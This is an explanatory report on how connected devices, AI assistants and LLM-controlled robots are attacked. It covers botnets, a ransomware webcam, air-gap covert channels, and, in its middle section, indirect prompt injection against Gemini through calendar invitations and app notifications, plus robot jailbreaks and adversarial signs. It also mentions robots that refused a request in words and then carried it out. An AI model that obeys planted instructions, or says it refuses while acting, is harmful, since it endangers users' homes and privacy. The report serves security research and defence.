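Unit 42 found a seventh version of the malware on 3 February, before the March seizures, and published its analysis in August. The new version looks up its control servers in a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, where police cannot seize a name as they can an ordinary web address. If that fails, it connects to a hidden server on the anonymity network Tor. The developers also removed the code that searched for new devices, which suggests to Unit 42 that separate programs now infect them. So a company that finds this version on a TV box can no longer tell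 from the malware alone how it got there.

### Kimwolf in company and government networks

TV boxes are less common in offices than in homes, but many offices have the proxy software that gave Kimwolf a way in. Infoblox reported in January 2026 that nearly 25 percent of its cloud customers had looked up a Kimwolf domain name since 1 October 2025. Its customers are mostly large companies and institutions, in fields from education to healthcare.

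When Kimwolf's operators sent a request through a proxy in an office, the device there, perhaps an employee's phone, had to query a server to look up the address for a domain name. Infoblox runs that server for its customers and records the lookup. The record indicates that somebody used the device to probe for vulnerable equipment, but it does not show that the probe found or infected any. In many cases the customer's own settings blocked the lookup, which ended the attempt. Infoblox does not expect to find many infected devices among its customers, since Kimwolf mainly infects TV boxes.

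It is also hard to tell which device made a lookup. A lookup may pass through several servers before it reaches Infoblox, and a few of those Infoblox traced came from servers that answer lookups from anyone on the internet. Infoblox's researcher had noticed the odd lookups months earlier but mistakenly attributed them to Aisuru. They were explained only after Brundage supplied the exact time of a known Kimwolf scan to compare with the logs.

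The 25 percent is also a total for more than three months. On the busiest day, Kimwolf's operators probed 8 percent of the customers. Over 20 percent of customers looked up an address that IPIDEA's software uses, a sign that proxy software may be running on their networks, whether or not Kimwolf used it.

KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Spur, which identifies proxy traffic, looked for proxies from IPIDEA and ten other services that seemed open to the same trick. Spur found them in 298 government networks, 318 utility companies, 166 hospitals and healthcare companies, and 141 banks and financial companies. Synthient counted at least 33,000 affected addresses at universities and colleges and nearly 8,000 proxies in government networks.

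Spur's co-founder Riley Kilmer called it "kind of terrifying" that many of the government networks belonged to the US Department of Defense. But Kilmer added that the organisations may keep these devices apart from their important systems, in which case access to one would be of little use. A visitor's phone on a hospital's guest Wi-Fi could count the same as a phone on the network that holds patient records. Spur reports how many organisations were affected but not how many it examined, so its figures do not show how common the problem is in any industry.

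Proxy services sell access by location, so someone who wants to spy on a particular organisation and knows it has a proxy on its network can request a connection through it and then explore the network. Researchers at the University of Sherbrooke in Canada described the same risk in 2022 for an earlier service, 911S5, whose customers could reach internal web portals through an infected machine. A rented proxy might also let a distant attacker try robot attacks that require local network access, such as the one Laflamme found against the Unitree G1. Neither Spur nor Infoblox reports an intruder using a proxy to break into an office computer.

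### An office phone, a printer and a video decoder

Microsoft has described one case in which spies entered through office devices. In April 2019, its researchers noticed devices at several customers communicating with servers that belonged to a hacking group they already knew. The group had broken into an internet phone, an office printer and a video decoder, which converts a video signal for display. Two of the devices still had the manufacturer's default password, and the third lacked its latest security update.

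The intruders used the devices to get into company networks. They then recorded network traffic and scanned for other poorly protected devices. They moved from one device to the next, leaving a small program on each so they could return. They also listed the networks' administrator groups and looked for accounts with higher privileges that would give access to more valuable data.

Microsoft calls the group Strontium. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, identifies it as APT28 and calls it "highly likely Russian". The group was capable but did not need advanced techniques to get in. Changing two passwords and installing one update would have closed all three routes it used.

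The case is good evidence that intruders can enter an organisation through a connected device, but weaker evidence of what they do next. Microsoft caught the intrusions early and could not determine what the group wanted. It does not report that the intruders reached a particular computer or stole a file. Over the previous year, Microsoft had sent nearly 1,400 warnings to people and organisations that Strontium had targeted or broken into, but it does not say how many of those attacks involved a connected device.

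### A webcam in a ransomware attack

*Camera off* (2025), by the London-based security consultancy S-RM, describes an attack the firm investigated in which a device did serious damage to computers. The attacker was Akira, a group that uses ransomware, software that encrypts an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand payment for restoring them. Akira was responsible for 15 percent of the incidents S-RM handled in 2024.

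The attackers got in through a remote access system that the victim had exposed to the internet, not through the webcam. They installed a program to keep their access, stole data, then moved to a Windows server and tried to start the ransomware there. The victim's endpoint detection and response software, which watches computers for suspicious behaviour, quarantined the file before the attackers could open it.

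Akira had already scanned the network and found several webcams and a fingerprint scanner. One webcam had serious flaws that let an outsider run commands on it. It ran a small version of Linux, and Akira had a Linux version of its ransomware. The webcam had no security software, and S-RM doubts that it had enough storage to hold any.

The Akira attackers ran their ransomware on the webcam and encrypted files on the server through ordinary file sharing, which lets one machine open and change files stored on another. Nobody was monitoring the webcam, and the security software had no malicious program on the server to detect. The unusual traffic from the webcam to the server could have raised an alarm, but the victim was not monitoring that either. Akira went on to encrypt files across the network.

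The attackers were therefore already in the network when they used the webcam to get around a defence. Without it they would still have had the stolen data and control of parts of the network, and they might have found another unprotected machine. A household with a hacked camera but no intruder on its computers is in a different situation. The attack does show that a device with access to a computer's shared files can harm that computer without taking control of it, which matters for any office where cameras and file servers are on the same network.

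### Cameras as targets in their own right

No public account from 2026 appears to document an intruder using a connected device as a foothold to break into computers. The Kimwolf investigations come closest, but they describe attacks on other devices.

Recent reports on state hackers and devices have dealt largely with cameras. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, wrote in March 2026 that users are unlikely to keep up with the many flaws in internet cameras, which governments can exploit. The remedies it passes on from Check Point include keeping surveillance cameras away from corporate systems. Nozomi Networks' *Far from the Battlefield, Easily Hacked IP Cameras Help APT28 Track NATO* describes how the group behind the 2019 office intrusions used hacked cameras to follow NATO supply routes.

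In that campaign the group wanted the pictures, so it had no need to go on to attack a computer. Nozomi still advises owners to separate their cameras from business systems so that attackers cannot use a hacked camera to reach them. The advice is a sensible precaution, but it is not evidence that this happened.

### Why there are so few known cases

The small number of published cases could mean that attackers rarely use devices to reach computers, or that investigators rarely notice when they do. Both are probably true to some extent, but the available evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

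Security companies mostly see activity on their own customers' networks. Infoblox sees the DNS lookups of organisations that pay it to filter them, and S-RM sees attacks on organisations that call it in. Microsoft sees much more, but it found the Strontium devices because it was watching servers it already associated with the group. If the intruders had connected to a new server, they might have kept using the office phone as a foothold unnoticed. Kimwolf and Akira were both easy to notice. At one point Kimwolf's devices made so many lookups that its domain ranked above Google's in a public list of the most requested domains, and ransomware attackers reveal themselves because they want payment.

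Connected devices also record little about what happens to them. A computer can log logins and programs and send the log to a security team, but the webcam in the Akira case had no such protection. Microsoft adds that the customer's IT department usually does not know the devices are on the network. The problem is worse at home. KrebsOnSecurity points out that most people have neither the tools nor the knowledge to monitor their own network traffic, so a family whose laptop was attacked through a TV box would have little chance of finding out how.

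Companies also choose which cases to publish. S-RM wrote about the webcam because it was new and surprising rather than typical, and many of the companies that report on connected devices sell products to secure them. Published cases therefore tend to be more dramatic than the usual attack, and an unknown number of others remain hidden for lack of logs.

Academic research offers little real-world evidence of attacks involving connected devices. *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (Brown, Tuptuk and colleagues, 2025) collected 543 papers, of which 253 dealt with attacks. It classed 112 of these as laboratory experiments, 71 as speculation by experts, 51 as simulations and only 5 as real-world evidence. Even those 5 may not describe crimes, because the category includes researchers' demonstrations of attacks on real devices.

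However, the review is not a fair measure of how often attacks happen. It covered only peer-reviewed or similar academic work and some government documents, so it would have left out an investigation such as S-RM's. Its search terms were also meant to exclude business and industrial settings, where an intruder is most likely to move from a device to a valuable computer.

### Robot vacuums

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of anyone using a robot vacuum to reach a computer. Security companies and journalists describe it as a possibility. Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked* warns that a hacked robot "can become a launchpad" for attacks on phones and computers on the same network, and Digital Trends wrote that the Shark flaw could give an attacker a foothold in the home, but neither gives an example.

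The 2024 hijackings of Ecovacs robot vacuums were harassment, with no reported attempt to reach a computer. Lists of the devices in the Kimwolf botnet include TV boxes, photo frames and cameras, but not vacuums. A vacuum would need different malware unless it ran Android with an open debugging tool.

The lack of logs could hide such a case, but criminals also have ordinary reasons to prefer other routes. Akira's attackers entered through a remote access system that was already open to the internet and led directly to the victim's computers. Hacking a vacuum would have given them control of only a small device in the same building.

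No public case appears to show a robot vacuum reaching an air-gapped computer. The Strontium and Akira intrusions both depended on a network connection between the device and other machines, which an air-gapped computer lacks.

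## Experiments on AI assistants that control devices

The attackers described so far all relied on a weakness in a device or its maker's servers, such as a software flaw, a factory password or a service left open. An AI assistant can give an outsider control of a device that has no such weakness. Google's Gemini, for example, can read out its user's emails and appointments, switch on lights, open motorised windows and start apps on a phone. Anyone who knows the user's address can send an email or an invitation. If the assistant treats a sentence in that message as the user's instruction to open a window, it opens the window with a normal command.

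DJI's servers failed because they never checked what a genuine customer was allowed to do. With an AI assistant, the device can make that check correctly, because the assistant has permission to operate it, but nothing checks where the instruction came from.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which attackers type instructions into the assistant themselves, from indirect prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in material that the assistant later reads while working for someone else. The problem is hard to eliminate because a language model receives the owner's request and the attacker's message together as text. Developers can label the parts, but the model may still follow the attacker's instructions.

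### Calendar invitations that opened windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested attacks on the live versions of Gemini's web and mobile apps and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They used only their own accounts, so the attacks affected only their own data and homes.

The attacker in these experiments has ordinary computing skills, a laptop and the victim's email address, and knows nothing about Gemini's internal design. The attacker sends an email or calendar invitation, or shares a document, with the planted text in its subject line or title. The attack starts when the victim asks Gemini about new emails or upcoming meetings.

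The victim's settings determine whether a stranger's invitation reaches the calendar. Google lets users accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after responding by email. The researchers assume that most people keep the default, but did not survey users. They point out that a spouse, a boss or a former friend would count as a known sender.

Google had anticipated part of the problem. Gemini has a main model that plans each task and separate agents that each handle one service, such as Calendar, Gmail or Google Home. Only the main model can start an agent, which should keep text in a calendar entry from setting off the Google Home agent. But the calendar agent passes what it finds, including the title of a planted invitation, to the main model. The researchers got past the restriction by wording the text so that the main model would act on it only after the user's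 next ordinary reply.

They used this method to open the windows in an apartment, turn on the boiler and switch on the lights. On Android phones they made the assistant start Zoom and stream video of the user. They also made it open a web page, which revealed the phone's approximate location and began downloading a file. In other tests the assistant sent the titles of six meetings, or the subject of an email, to a server the researchers controlled. It also read out abuse, promoted an investment and deleted a calendar event.

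The paper counts 14 attacks, but its text describes no separate run for three of them. The researchers inferred phishing from the investment link, cited someone else's earlier work for disinformation, and argued from the email theft that a self-spreading worm would be possible. The paper doesn't report how many times they tried each attack or how often it worked. The study is strong evidence that the attacks were possible on products in public use, but it doesn't show how reliable they were.

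None of the attacks reached another computer on the victim's network. A person or program would still have had to open the downloaded file, the same obstacle that attackers face on an isolated computer. The video stream is more worrying than the windows for the security of an isolated computer, because a phone in the same room has a camera and microphone.

Google Home can also control thermostats, so planted text could in principle change the temperature around an isolated computer, as Mirsky, Guri and Elovici did through an air-conditioning system. Nassi and colleagues did not try this, and the temperature changes could only send signals to malware already on the computer.

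### The researchers' risk ratings

Nassi and colleagues rated each attack with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored the harm on four scales (financial, operational, safety and privacy) and kept the highest score. Their likelihood rating measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone carries it out. It averages six scores from 0 to 3, covering the equipment, skill, prior knowledge and preparation time the attacker needs, how often the opportunity arises, and how much the victim has to do. Nearly all the attacks averaged 2.5, just above the threshold of 2.4 for "very likely".

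| Attack | Rating without defences | Researchers' estimate with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting titles, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

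The paper reports that 73 percent of the threats rate high or above, but its own list shows 10 of 14, or 71 percent. These ratings are fairly robust, since the same ten would still rate high or above if every attack's likelihood total were one point lower.

The estimates with defences are much more fragile. The researchers did not test them but assumed that an attacker facing five proposed defences would need a cluster of specialised processors, doctoral-level skill in AI, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. These assumptions give an average score of 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any of the six scores would move the attacks up a class, and the six now rated medium would return to high.

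### Google's fix and a way around it

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Before publication, Google expanded its confirmation requests for sensitive actions, including device control, tightened its handling of web links, and added a classifier trained to recognise planted instructions. Google reports that it reran the original attacks and many variations to check the changes. In its statement, Google called the attack techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had run them on products in everyday use.

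Within six months of the first report, Or Yair, one of the three researchers, ran a test from outside Google. The results appeared only in June 2026, in *Gemini's Secret Affair*, a report from Yair's employer, the security company SafeBreach. When Yair tried the original method again, Gemini refused every time, though the report doesn't give the number of attempts. Yair then found another way in, through message notifications from apps such as WhatsApp. The user's ordinary reply counted as approval for an action the user did not know about. This method again controlled home appliances and streamed video. It also stored false information in Gemini's long-term memory and set up a recurring task, neither of which the earlier method had managed.

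Yair found the weakness by trial and error, and the account mentions no special equipment. This weakens the earlier assumption that attacking a defended assistant would take months and a processor cluster, although Google's defences differed from the five the researchers had proposed. Yair reported the new method on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier stopped it.

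According to The Hacker News (2026), there is no evidence that anyone used the notification technique in a real attack. Planted instructions do appear outside laboratories, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studies how common they are and what their writers are trying to achieve.

Asking users to confirm an action protects them only if they know what they are approving. This is hardest to ensure with a voice assistant, because someone driving may answer a spoken question without looking at the screen. An on-screen message that names the action and requires a tap would probably be safer for a window or a door lock, though less convenient.

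Other defences limit what the assistant can do after reading a stranger's text. Nassi and colleagues suggest that once an assistant has read outside material, it should need the user's approval before starting another agent. They also suggest comparing the assistant's planned actions with and without that material, and asking the user if they differ. Unlike a classifier, these measures don't have to recognise an attack. The researchers give no measured results for either, and frequent requests for approval could teach people to agree without reading.

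Owners can also switch off the connections they don't need. An assistant without access to the windows cannot open them, no matter what it reads. The researchers recommend this but do not want safety to depend on it, because most users are not security experts and may not understand the permissions they have given.

### Which parts of AI-run robots researchers have attacked

Robots that run on foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) have more parts to attack than a household assistant does. Gong and colleagues sort the research on these robots into four layers by where a problem enters: the model, the robot's own sensing and control, the outside services it depends on, and governance. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on the first three. The governance layer covers accountability for the resulting harm and has no technical attacks of its own.

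At the model layer, an attacker can corrupt the training data so that a hidden trigger later changes the robot's behaviour. Such attacks often succeed but usually require control over the training process. Misleading a finished model with instructions, objects or writing that it sees requires less access. At the robot layer, researchers have used sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser and lasers to hide objects from lidar. They have also exploited weaknesses in the software that carries messages between a robot's components.

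Attacks on outside services most resemble the vacuum flaws at DJI and Shark. In one study that Gong and colleagues describe, a robot vacuum sent its observations to a language model in the cloud and received commands back. An attacker with access to that connection could hide obstacles from the model, give the user false reports, or replace a safe movement command with an unsafe one. The attack gave control of the vacuum, but not of a nearby computer.

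Gong and colleagues conclude that evaluations in this field typically use only simulators, standard datasets or a limited range of robots, and that it remains unclear how well the findings apply to other machines and surroundings. They do not count how many of the 96 papers used real robots.

### Experiments on real robots

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested two real robots, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal whose planning ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Unitree's Go2 robot dog, which used GPT-3.5. They also tested a self-driving model, but only on seven short video clips. One language model repeatedly reworded a harmful request while others judged the response and checked that the robot could carry it out. The robots refused direct requests, but the reworded ones often succeeded in every trial.

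This was jailbreaking, in which the person giving the commands gets around the model's safety training. It shows that a language model can direct a real robot to do harm, but the attacker could already give the robot orders. A stranger who plants text first has to get the robot to read it.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used printed signs to attack systems whose models interpret camera images and choose what to do next. A sign in the camera's view could steer that choice without anyone touching the machine or entering its network. In simulation, the best success rates were 95.5 percent for a drone system that tracks objects, 81.8 percent for a driving system and 72.8 percent for a drone making an emergency landing. On a real robotic vehicle, the best rate was at least 87 percent.

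A sign with a command on it did not always work, so the researchers used software to tune its wording and appearance. Their attacker knew the robot's task and standing instructions and could test signs on the same model beforehand. A passer-by would not normally have these advantages, but someone who had bought the same product might.

The household tests in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) took place entirely in a simulator. The researchers planted instructions, such as one to break an object, among the observations that a group of robots received. The simulator does not model fire, injury or damage, so the researchers inferred the danger from the robots' actions.

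Misleading the model does not always make the robot act. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, notes that attempts to misuse robots often produce no physical action, because the model's output must also be a valid command that the robot can carry out. Conversely, Gong and colleagues describe robots that refused a request in words and then carried it out. Testing only the model's written output can therefore overstate the danger or miss it.

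This also limits what is known about defences. According to Gong and colleagues, many defences against planted or manipulative instructions were designed for chatbots, and researchers usually test whether the model refuses rather than what the robot does. One defence uses a second language model to compare the robot's commands with the user's original request. It led to fewer substituted commands but added a substantial delay, which matters in a moving machine. The trick that worked on the first model may also work on the second. Gong and colleagues propose monitors that fail in different ways from the model they check. A fixed limit on speed or distance would be a simple example.

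### Cheaper attacks on unfamiliar devices

AI can also help attackers find ordinary flaws. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will make it worthwhile to attack products that criminals used to ignore. Their model of a criminal's earnings is simple:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

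An app with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Criminals therefore concentrate on popular software and use the same attack on every victim. Language models could lower the cost of finding flaws, which would make products with few users profitable targets. They could also raise the profit per victim by adapting each attack to what is on the victim's device.

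To test the first part, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them severe. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw.

The researchers judged that this was not yet profitable. To recover $90, an attacker who reached 1,000 users would need to make only 9 cents from each, not counting the cost of checking reports and building the attack. Most of that remaining cost was human labour, which better models can reduce.

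The paper makes an argument about connected devices but does not test it directly. Hijacked devices differ so much that an internet connection is often all they have in common, which is why criminals mostly use them to flood websites with traffic. A language model could explore an unfamiliar device, find its camera or microphone and use it to look for valuable information.

In the closest test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received access to five web servers running different software and was told to alter each one to record its users' passwords. It changed the code correctly on all five and restarted four. In another demonstration, the researchers had a model find devices on a local network and imitate them with fake web pages meant to trick the user. An attacker with access to a home network could use such pages against someone whose computer has no security flaws.

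Browser extensions are an easy case because anyone can read their code, whereas a vacuum's code usually has to be extracted and decoded first. The coding assistant used in the DJI discovery helped take apart a phone app, which is a similar step. The DJI case closely fits the paper's prediction because the flaw was simple and the product had thousands of users rather than millions, although the discoverer was not trying to make money.

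The evidence from 2026 gives less support to the prediction about tailored attacks. Kimwolf's operators hijacked some cameras, but the reports describe them making money only from the devices' internet connections. This is close to existing practice as Carlini and colleagues describe it. Criminals who quietly searched hacked cameras for secrets would be much harder to notice, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence against the prediction.

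The paper's account of what models cannot do is out of date. In early 2025 the researchers found that models could not build a working attack on an extension, and they considered models poor at finding new flaws in popular software. Models have improved greatly since then, so repeating the test on device firmware with a current model would be more informative than the original figures.

Defenders can also use language models to look for unsafe behaviour in smart homes. In *From Ideal to Real* (2026), a language model plays the resident. It receives a description of a room with seven devices, including a window, a heater and a coffee machine, then decides which to switch on and gives its reasons. The researchers' rules for the home include keeping the temperature within a set range while people are in.

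Finding a flaw protects users only if someone fixes it. Carlini and colleagues wrote to the developers of the vulnerable extensions, and only one replied and issued a fix. Connected devices whose makers have ended support have a similar problem, and making their flaws easier to find mainly helps attackers.

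## Laboratory tests of signals and sensors near an isolated computer

An air-gapped computer has no network connection that a hacked camera or voice assistant could use, but it still makes sounds, warms the air, switches lights on and off and gives off radio waves. Researchers have tested whether malicious software on the computer can use these side effects to send stolen data to a nearby device. They have also tested whether ordinary sensors, such as a robot vacuum's lidar, can pick up speech in the room.

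In covert channels of this kind, software encodes data by changing something it can control, such as the pitch of a sound, the load on the processor or the power to a USB port. A nearby device measures the resulting signal at regular intervals, and a program converts the measurements into ones and zeros. Messages usually start with a fixed pattern, so the receiving program can find the beginning, and end with a few check bits that reveal most errors.

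The signals are weak and mixed with noise from other sources. Sending each bit more slowly gives the receiver more time to tell the signal from the noise, so an attacker can usually gain distance or accuracy by giving up speed. The attacker also needs a receiver within range. *COVID-bit* (Guri, 2022) describes how an employee or visitor can carry a phone close to the computer, or the attacker can hide a small receiver near it, for instance by tampering with equipment before delivery.

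### Sound picked up by a smartwatch

In *SmartAttack*, Guri used a computer's loudspeaker to send data to a smartwatch. A program on the computer played tones between 18 and 22 kilohertz, around the upper limit of human hearing, and an app on the watch detected them. Programs do not normally need administrator rights to play sound. An attacker would have to infect the watch as well as the computer, and Guri suggests infecting the watch through a malicious app, a phishing message or a flaw in its wireless connections. The watch would then pick up the tones whenever its owner sat at the isolated computer, and send the data on over Wi-Fi or a mobile network.

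With a laptop's built-in speakers, the watch received 5 bits per second without an error at every distance from 1 to 9 metres. At 20 bits per second, about 4 percent of the bits were wrong at 5, 7 and 8 metres. At 50 bits per second, the error rate reached 12.5 percent at 6 metres, and the message failed completely at 8 metres but arrived without errors at 9. Guri suggests that echoes could explain this.

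Another possible explanation is that the tests were very short. Apart from 0 and 100 percent, the error rates for the laptop and for separate loudspeakers are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that Guri sent only about 24 bits at each setting. A channel that gets one bit in 20 wrong would still deliver all 24 correctly nearly 30 percent of the time. The results show that a watch can detect the signal from several metres away, but they are weak evidence of how reliably it does so.

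The watch also moves with its wearer. Guri measured reception at eight angles to the computer and found large differences in signal strength. According to the paper, a sleeve or wrist in the way typically weakens the signal by 10 to 15 decibels, and a torso between the watch and the speaker can weaken it by 30, which makes reception unreliable. Typing caused little interference because most keyboard noise is much lower in pitch.

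### USB power, read from a phone or a mouse

The USB channel that Choi and colleagues built is far slower, and its program needs administrator rights. They tested it on a Windows 10 laptop and an Ubuntu desktop, charging a Samsung phone and an iPhone from each. Both phones received 0.2 bits per second from the desktop and 0.25 from the laptop. An ordinary app on the Samsung read the battery status and decoded the message. For the iPhone, the researchers watched the charging symbol on the screen.

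The team also tested five peripherals, three of which worked on the laptop. A mouse carried 1 bit per second, and a webcam and a USB hub each carried 0.25. A keyboard and a wireless headset's adapter gave no usable signal, and none of the five worked on the Ubuntu desktop. The team recovered a 48-bit message without errors when the radio antenna touched the cable, but did not measure error rates for any of the three methods.

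A person at the desk might notice this channel. When the program switches the mouse off, its light goes out and the pointer stops working. A charging phone's screen may light up repeatedly, although a fully charged phone's screen did not in the tests. Choi and colleagues therefore expect an attacker to wait until nobody is at the computer. A phone left charging overnight would suit this, but few sites with air-gapped computers are likely to allow it.

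### Radio waves from a busy processor

An attacker can sometimes send data out of a computer without administrator rights. In the *COVID-bit* experiments, Guri used an ordinary program that only made the processor work and rest in a fixed rhythm. A computer's power supply switches current on and off thousands of times a second, which gives off weak, low-frequency radio waves. The switching speed depends on how hard the processor is working, so the program can control the signal. The method also worked from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that normally keeps programs away from the real hardware, but the signal was 2 to 8 decibels weaker.

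The receiver was a phone or laptop with a one-dollar loop antenna plugged into its headphone socket. The device's audio chip recorded the radio signal as if it were sound. Guri suggests disguising the antenna as a pair of headphones.

Two desktop computers produced a usable signal up to 2 metres away. The signal from a third faded out at about 60 centimetres and a laptop's at about a metre, while a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, worked only at close range. At the top speed of 1,000 bits per second, between 0.8 and 1.8 percent of bits from the desktops were received incorrectly. Guri tested the laptop only up to 100 bits per second, where there were no errors. Because the speed falls with distance, the paper's headline figures of 1,000 bits per second and 2 metres may not be achievable at the same time.

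Running other programs made little difference to the signal. One desktop's signal stayed at 30 decibels above the noise while the computer copied files, played video or did heavy calculations, and the laptop's signal fell from 39 decibels to between 33 and 35. Guri also measured the signal behind a 25-centimetre concrete wall, since an accomplice might be able to reach the corridor but not the room.

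### Radio commands to devices without a radio

These channels only carry data out. Staat and colleagues tested the opposite direction, in which an attacker sends commands to malicious software already on an isolated device. Earlier methods of sending signals in relied on a suitable sensor. One aimed a laser at a small indicator light, which can also detect light, and reached 18,200 bits per second over 25 metres, but it needed a clear line of sight. Another used kilowatts of radio power to disturb a temperature sensor and reached 2.5 bits per second.

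Staat and colleagues detected radio signals without a sensor by using the copper tracks on a circuit board, which pick up radio waves as a wire does. Many small processors contain a converter that measures voltages, and software can connect it to different tracks and pins. The team switched a transmitter on and off, stepped it through frequencies from 200 to 1,000 megahertz, and checked whether the converter's readings changed. They first tried 64 settings for each connection on two devices and found that eight were enough to capture most of the useful ones.

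They then tested 14 devices: eight cryptocurrency wallets, a small drone, three development boards and two boards of their own design. The wallets are pocket devices that store the keys to a person's cryptocurrency, and their makers advertise some of them as air-gapped. The devices' responses to radio varied widely. One wallet, the Ledger Flex, responded on 2 of its 44 possible connections, while one of the team's own boards responded on all 87. The drone gave one of the strongest signals, peaking at 62 decibels above the noise, compared with 11 for the weakest wallet.

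A device that responds to radio cannot necessarily receive data, and the team sent data to only one of the 14, a development board called the Nucleo-G474RE, using a 20-watt transmitter. At 3 metres the board received about 12,000 random bits without an error. At 20 metres it got 781 of 12,565 wrong, or 6.2 percent, which standard error correction could repair. Reception was similar from 5 metres away through a concrete wall. With a transmitter of about 50 milliwatts, the range was 1 metre.

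The paper also mentions speeds of up to 100,000 bits per second, but the evidence for that figure is a recording of 20 alternating bits that were still distinguishable. The better guide to what the researchers achieved is 1,000 bits per second, which is enough to deliver a 10-kilobyte program in 80 seconds.

The researchers replaced each wallet's processor with an identical blank one, because the original would not run their code, and tested the bare boards outside their cases. Their results show that the boards can pick up radio, but not that an attacker can break into a wallet. All the devices used processors from the STM32 family. The researchers believe that laptops and phones might also respond, but have not tested any.

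Six boards of the same model shared 55 combinations of connection and setting that responded to radio signals. An attacker could therefore buy a device of the same type and find the right settings before approaching the target.

### How long a secret takes to send

The time to send a secret is its size in bits divided by the channel's speed. At 0.25 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes 1,024 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The table gives times for three of the channels. It uses Guri's estimate of about 20,000 bits for an hour of typing, at 6 bits per key.

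| What the attacker wants | USB power, read from a phone (0.25 bits per second) | Ultrasound to a watch (20 bits per second) | Radio from the processor (1,000 bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 17 minutes | 13 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 4,096-bit RSA key | 4.6 hours | 3.4 minutes | 4 seconds |
| One hour of typing | 22 hours | 17 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 10-kilobyte document | 3.7 days | 67 minutes | 80 seconds |
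| One gigabyte | about 1,000 years | about 13 years | 93 days |
| One terabyte | about 1 million years | about 12,700 years | about 250 years |

Real transfers take longer because start patterns and check bits take up part of each message. *COVID-bit* sends 48 bits for every 32 bits of data, which makes the times in the last column 50% longer.

Errors also slow these channels, since a key with one wrong bit is usually useless, but they do not make short secrets safe. If 1 percent of bits arrive wrong, a 256-bit key arrives intact only about 8 percent of the time. The receiver cannot ask for a repeat, but the software can send the key several times, and the receiver can use the check bits to identify undamaged pieces. Five repeats would deliver a complete key more than nine times in ten and, at 1,000 bits per second, would take about two seconds.

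Other published channels are also slow. In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, they range from 1 to 8 bits per hour for heat, in the BitWhisper experiment, to 1,000 bits per second for a method that varies the current a computer draws from the mains. A magnetic signal from the processor to a phone reaches 5 bits per second, and radio emissions from USB data lines reach 160 to 640 bits per second. Even the fastest of these channels would need about 250 years to send a terabyte.

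Passwords, keys and access codes are therefore the secrets most at risk, along with short documents on the faster channels. Typing averages about 6 bits per second, so the watch channel could send everything a person types in real time, while the USB channel would fall almost a day behind for every hour of typing. Databases, video, large design files and large AI models are too big for these channels. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte.

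A stolen key is valuable only if the attacker can use it. Anyone with the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend its money from any computer, so wallets are an obvious target. An encryption key is useful to someone who has a copy of the encrypted files, perhaps from a stolen backup. A password that works only on the air-gapped computer is of little use to a remote attacker. An owner who keeps encrypted copies of large files on less protected machines should therefore treat the key as being as sensitive as the files.

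### Speech picked up by a vacuum's lidar

Sensors often respond to things they were not designed to measure. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, give the example of a microphone that reacts to laser light as if it were a voice. Sami and colleagues similarly used the robot vacuum's lidar to recover spoken digits. An attacker using this method needs no software on the computer whose loudspeaker is playing.

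The researchers used a Xiaomi Roborock S5 and a set of desktop computer speakers. The speakers played recorded digits at 70 decibels while the lidar pointed at a bin with a plastic bag, 20 centimetres from the speaker. The software identified the digits with 91 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Without cleaning the signal, accuracy was 45 percent. The software most often confused "four" with "five", because the two sounded almost identical at the lidar's low sampling rate.

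The software also told male from female voices 96 percent of the time, but picked the right speaker out of ten only 67.5 percent of the time. When a television soundbar right beside the bin played the opening music of one of ten American news programmes, the software identified the programme with more than 90 percent accuracy after 20 seconds. The researchers point out that a person's choice of news channel can reveal their political views.

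If errors are independent, software that is 91 percent accurate per digit would get all 16 digits of a payment card right about 22 percent of the time, and all nine digits of a US social security number about 43 percent of the time. An attacker could narrow down the possibilities by trying likely alternatives for the digits that the software tends to confuse. However, the experiment used recordings of single digits, and in a real call the software would also have to find the numbers within continuous speech.

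The team did not carry out the whole attack remotely. They took administrator control of the robot with a method that other researchers had published. The lidar normally switches its laser off when it stops spinning, so they added a small circuit to keep the laser on. They write that an attacker could do the same by changing the lidar's firmware, but they did not do this.

The attacker would need enough control of the robot to stop the lidar and read its raw signal. The DJI flaw exposed only built-in functions, so it would probably not have been enough. The Shark flaw gave administrator control, but nobody has reported trying this experiment on a Shark. If a vacuum has a microphone that an intruder can switch on, the intruder does not need the lidar and would hear ordinary speech instead of guessing at digits.

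The lidar picks up sound from a loudspeaker, such as the other side of a video call, but does not reveal files on the computer. An air-gapped computer cannot receive outside calls, so the more likely victim is someone working from home on an ordinary laptop with a vacuum parked in the same room.

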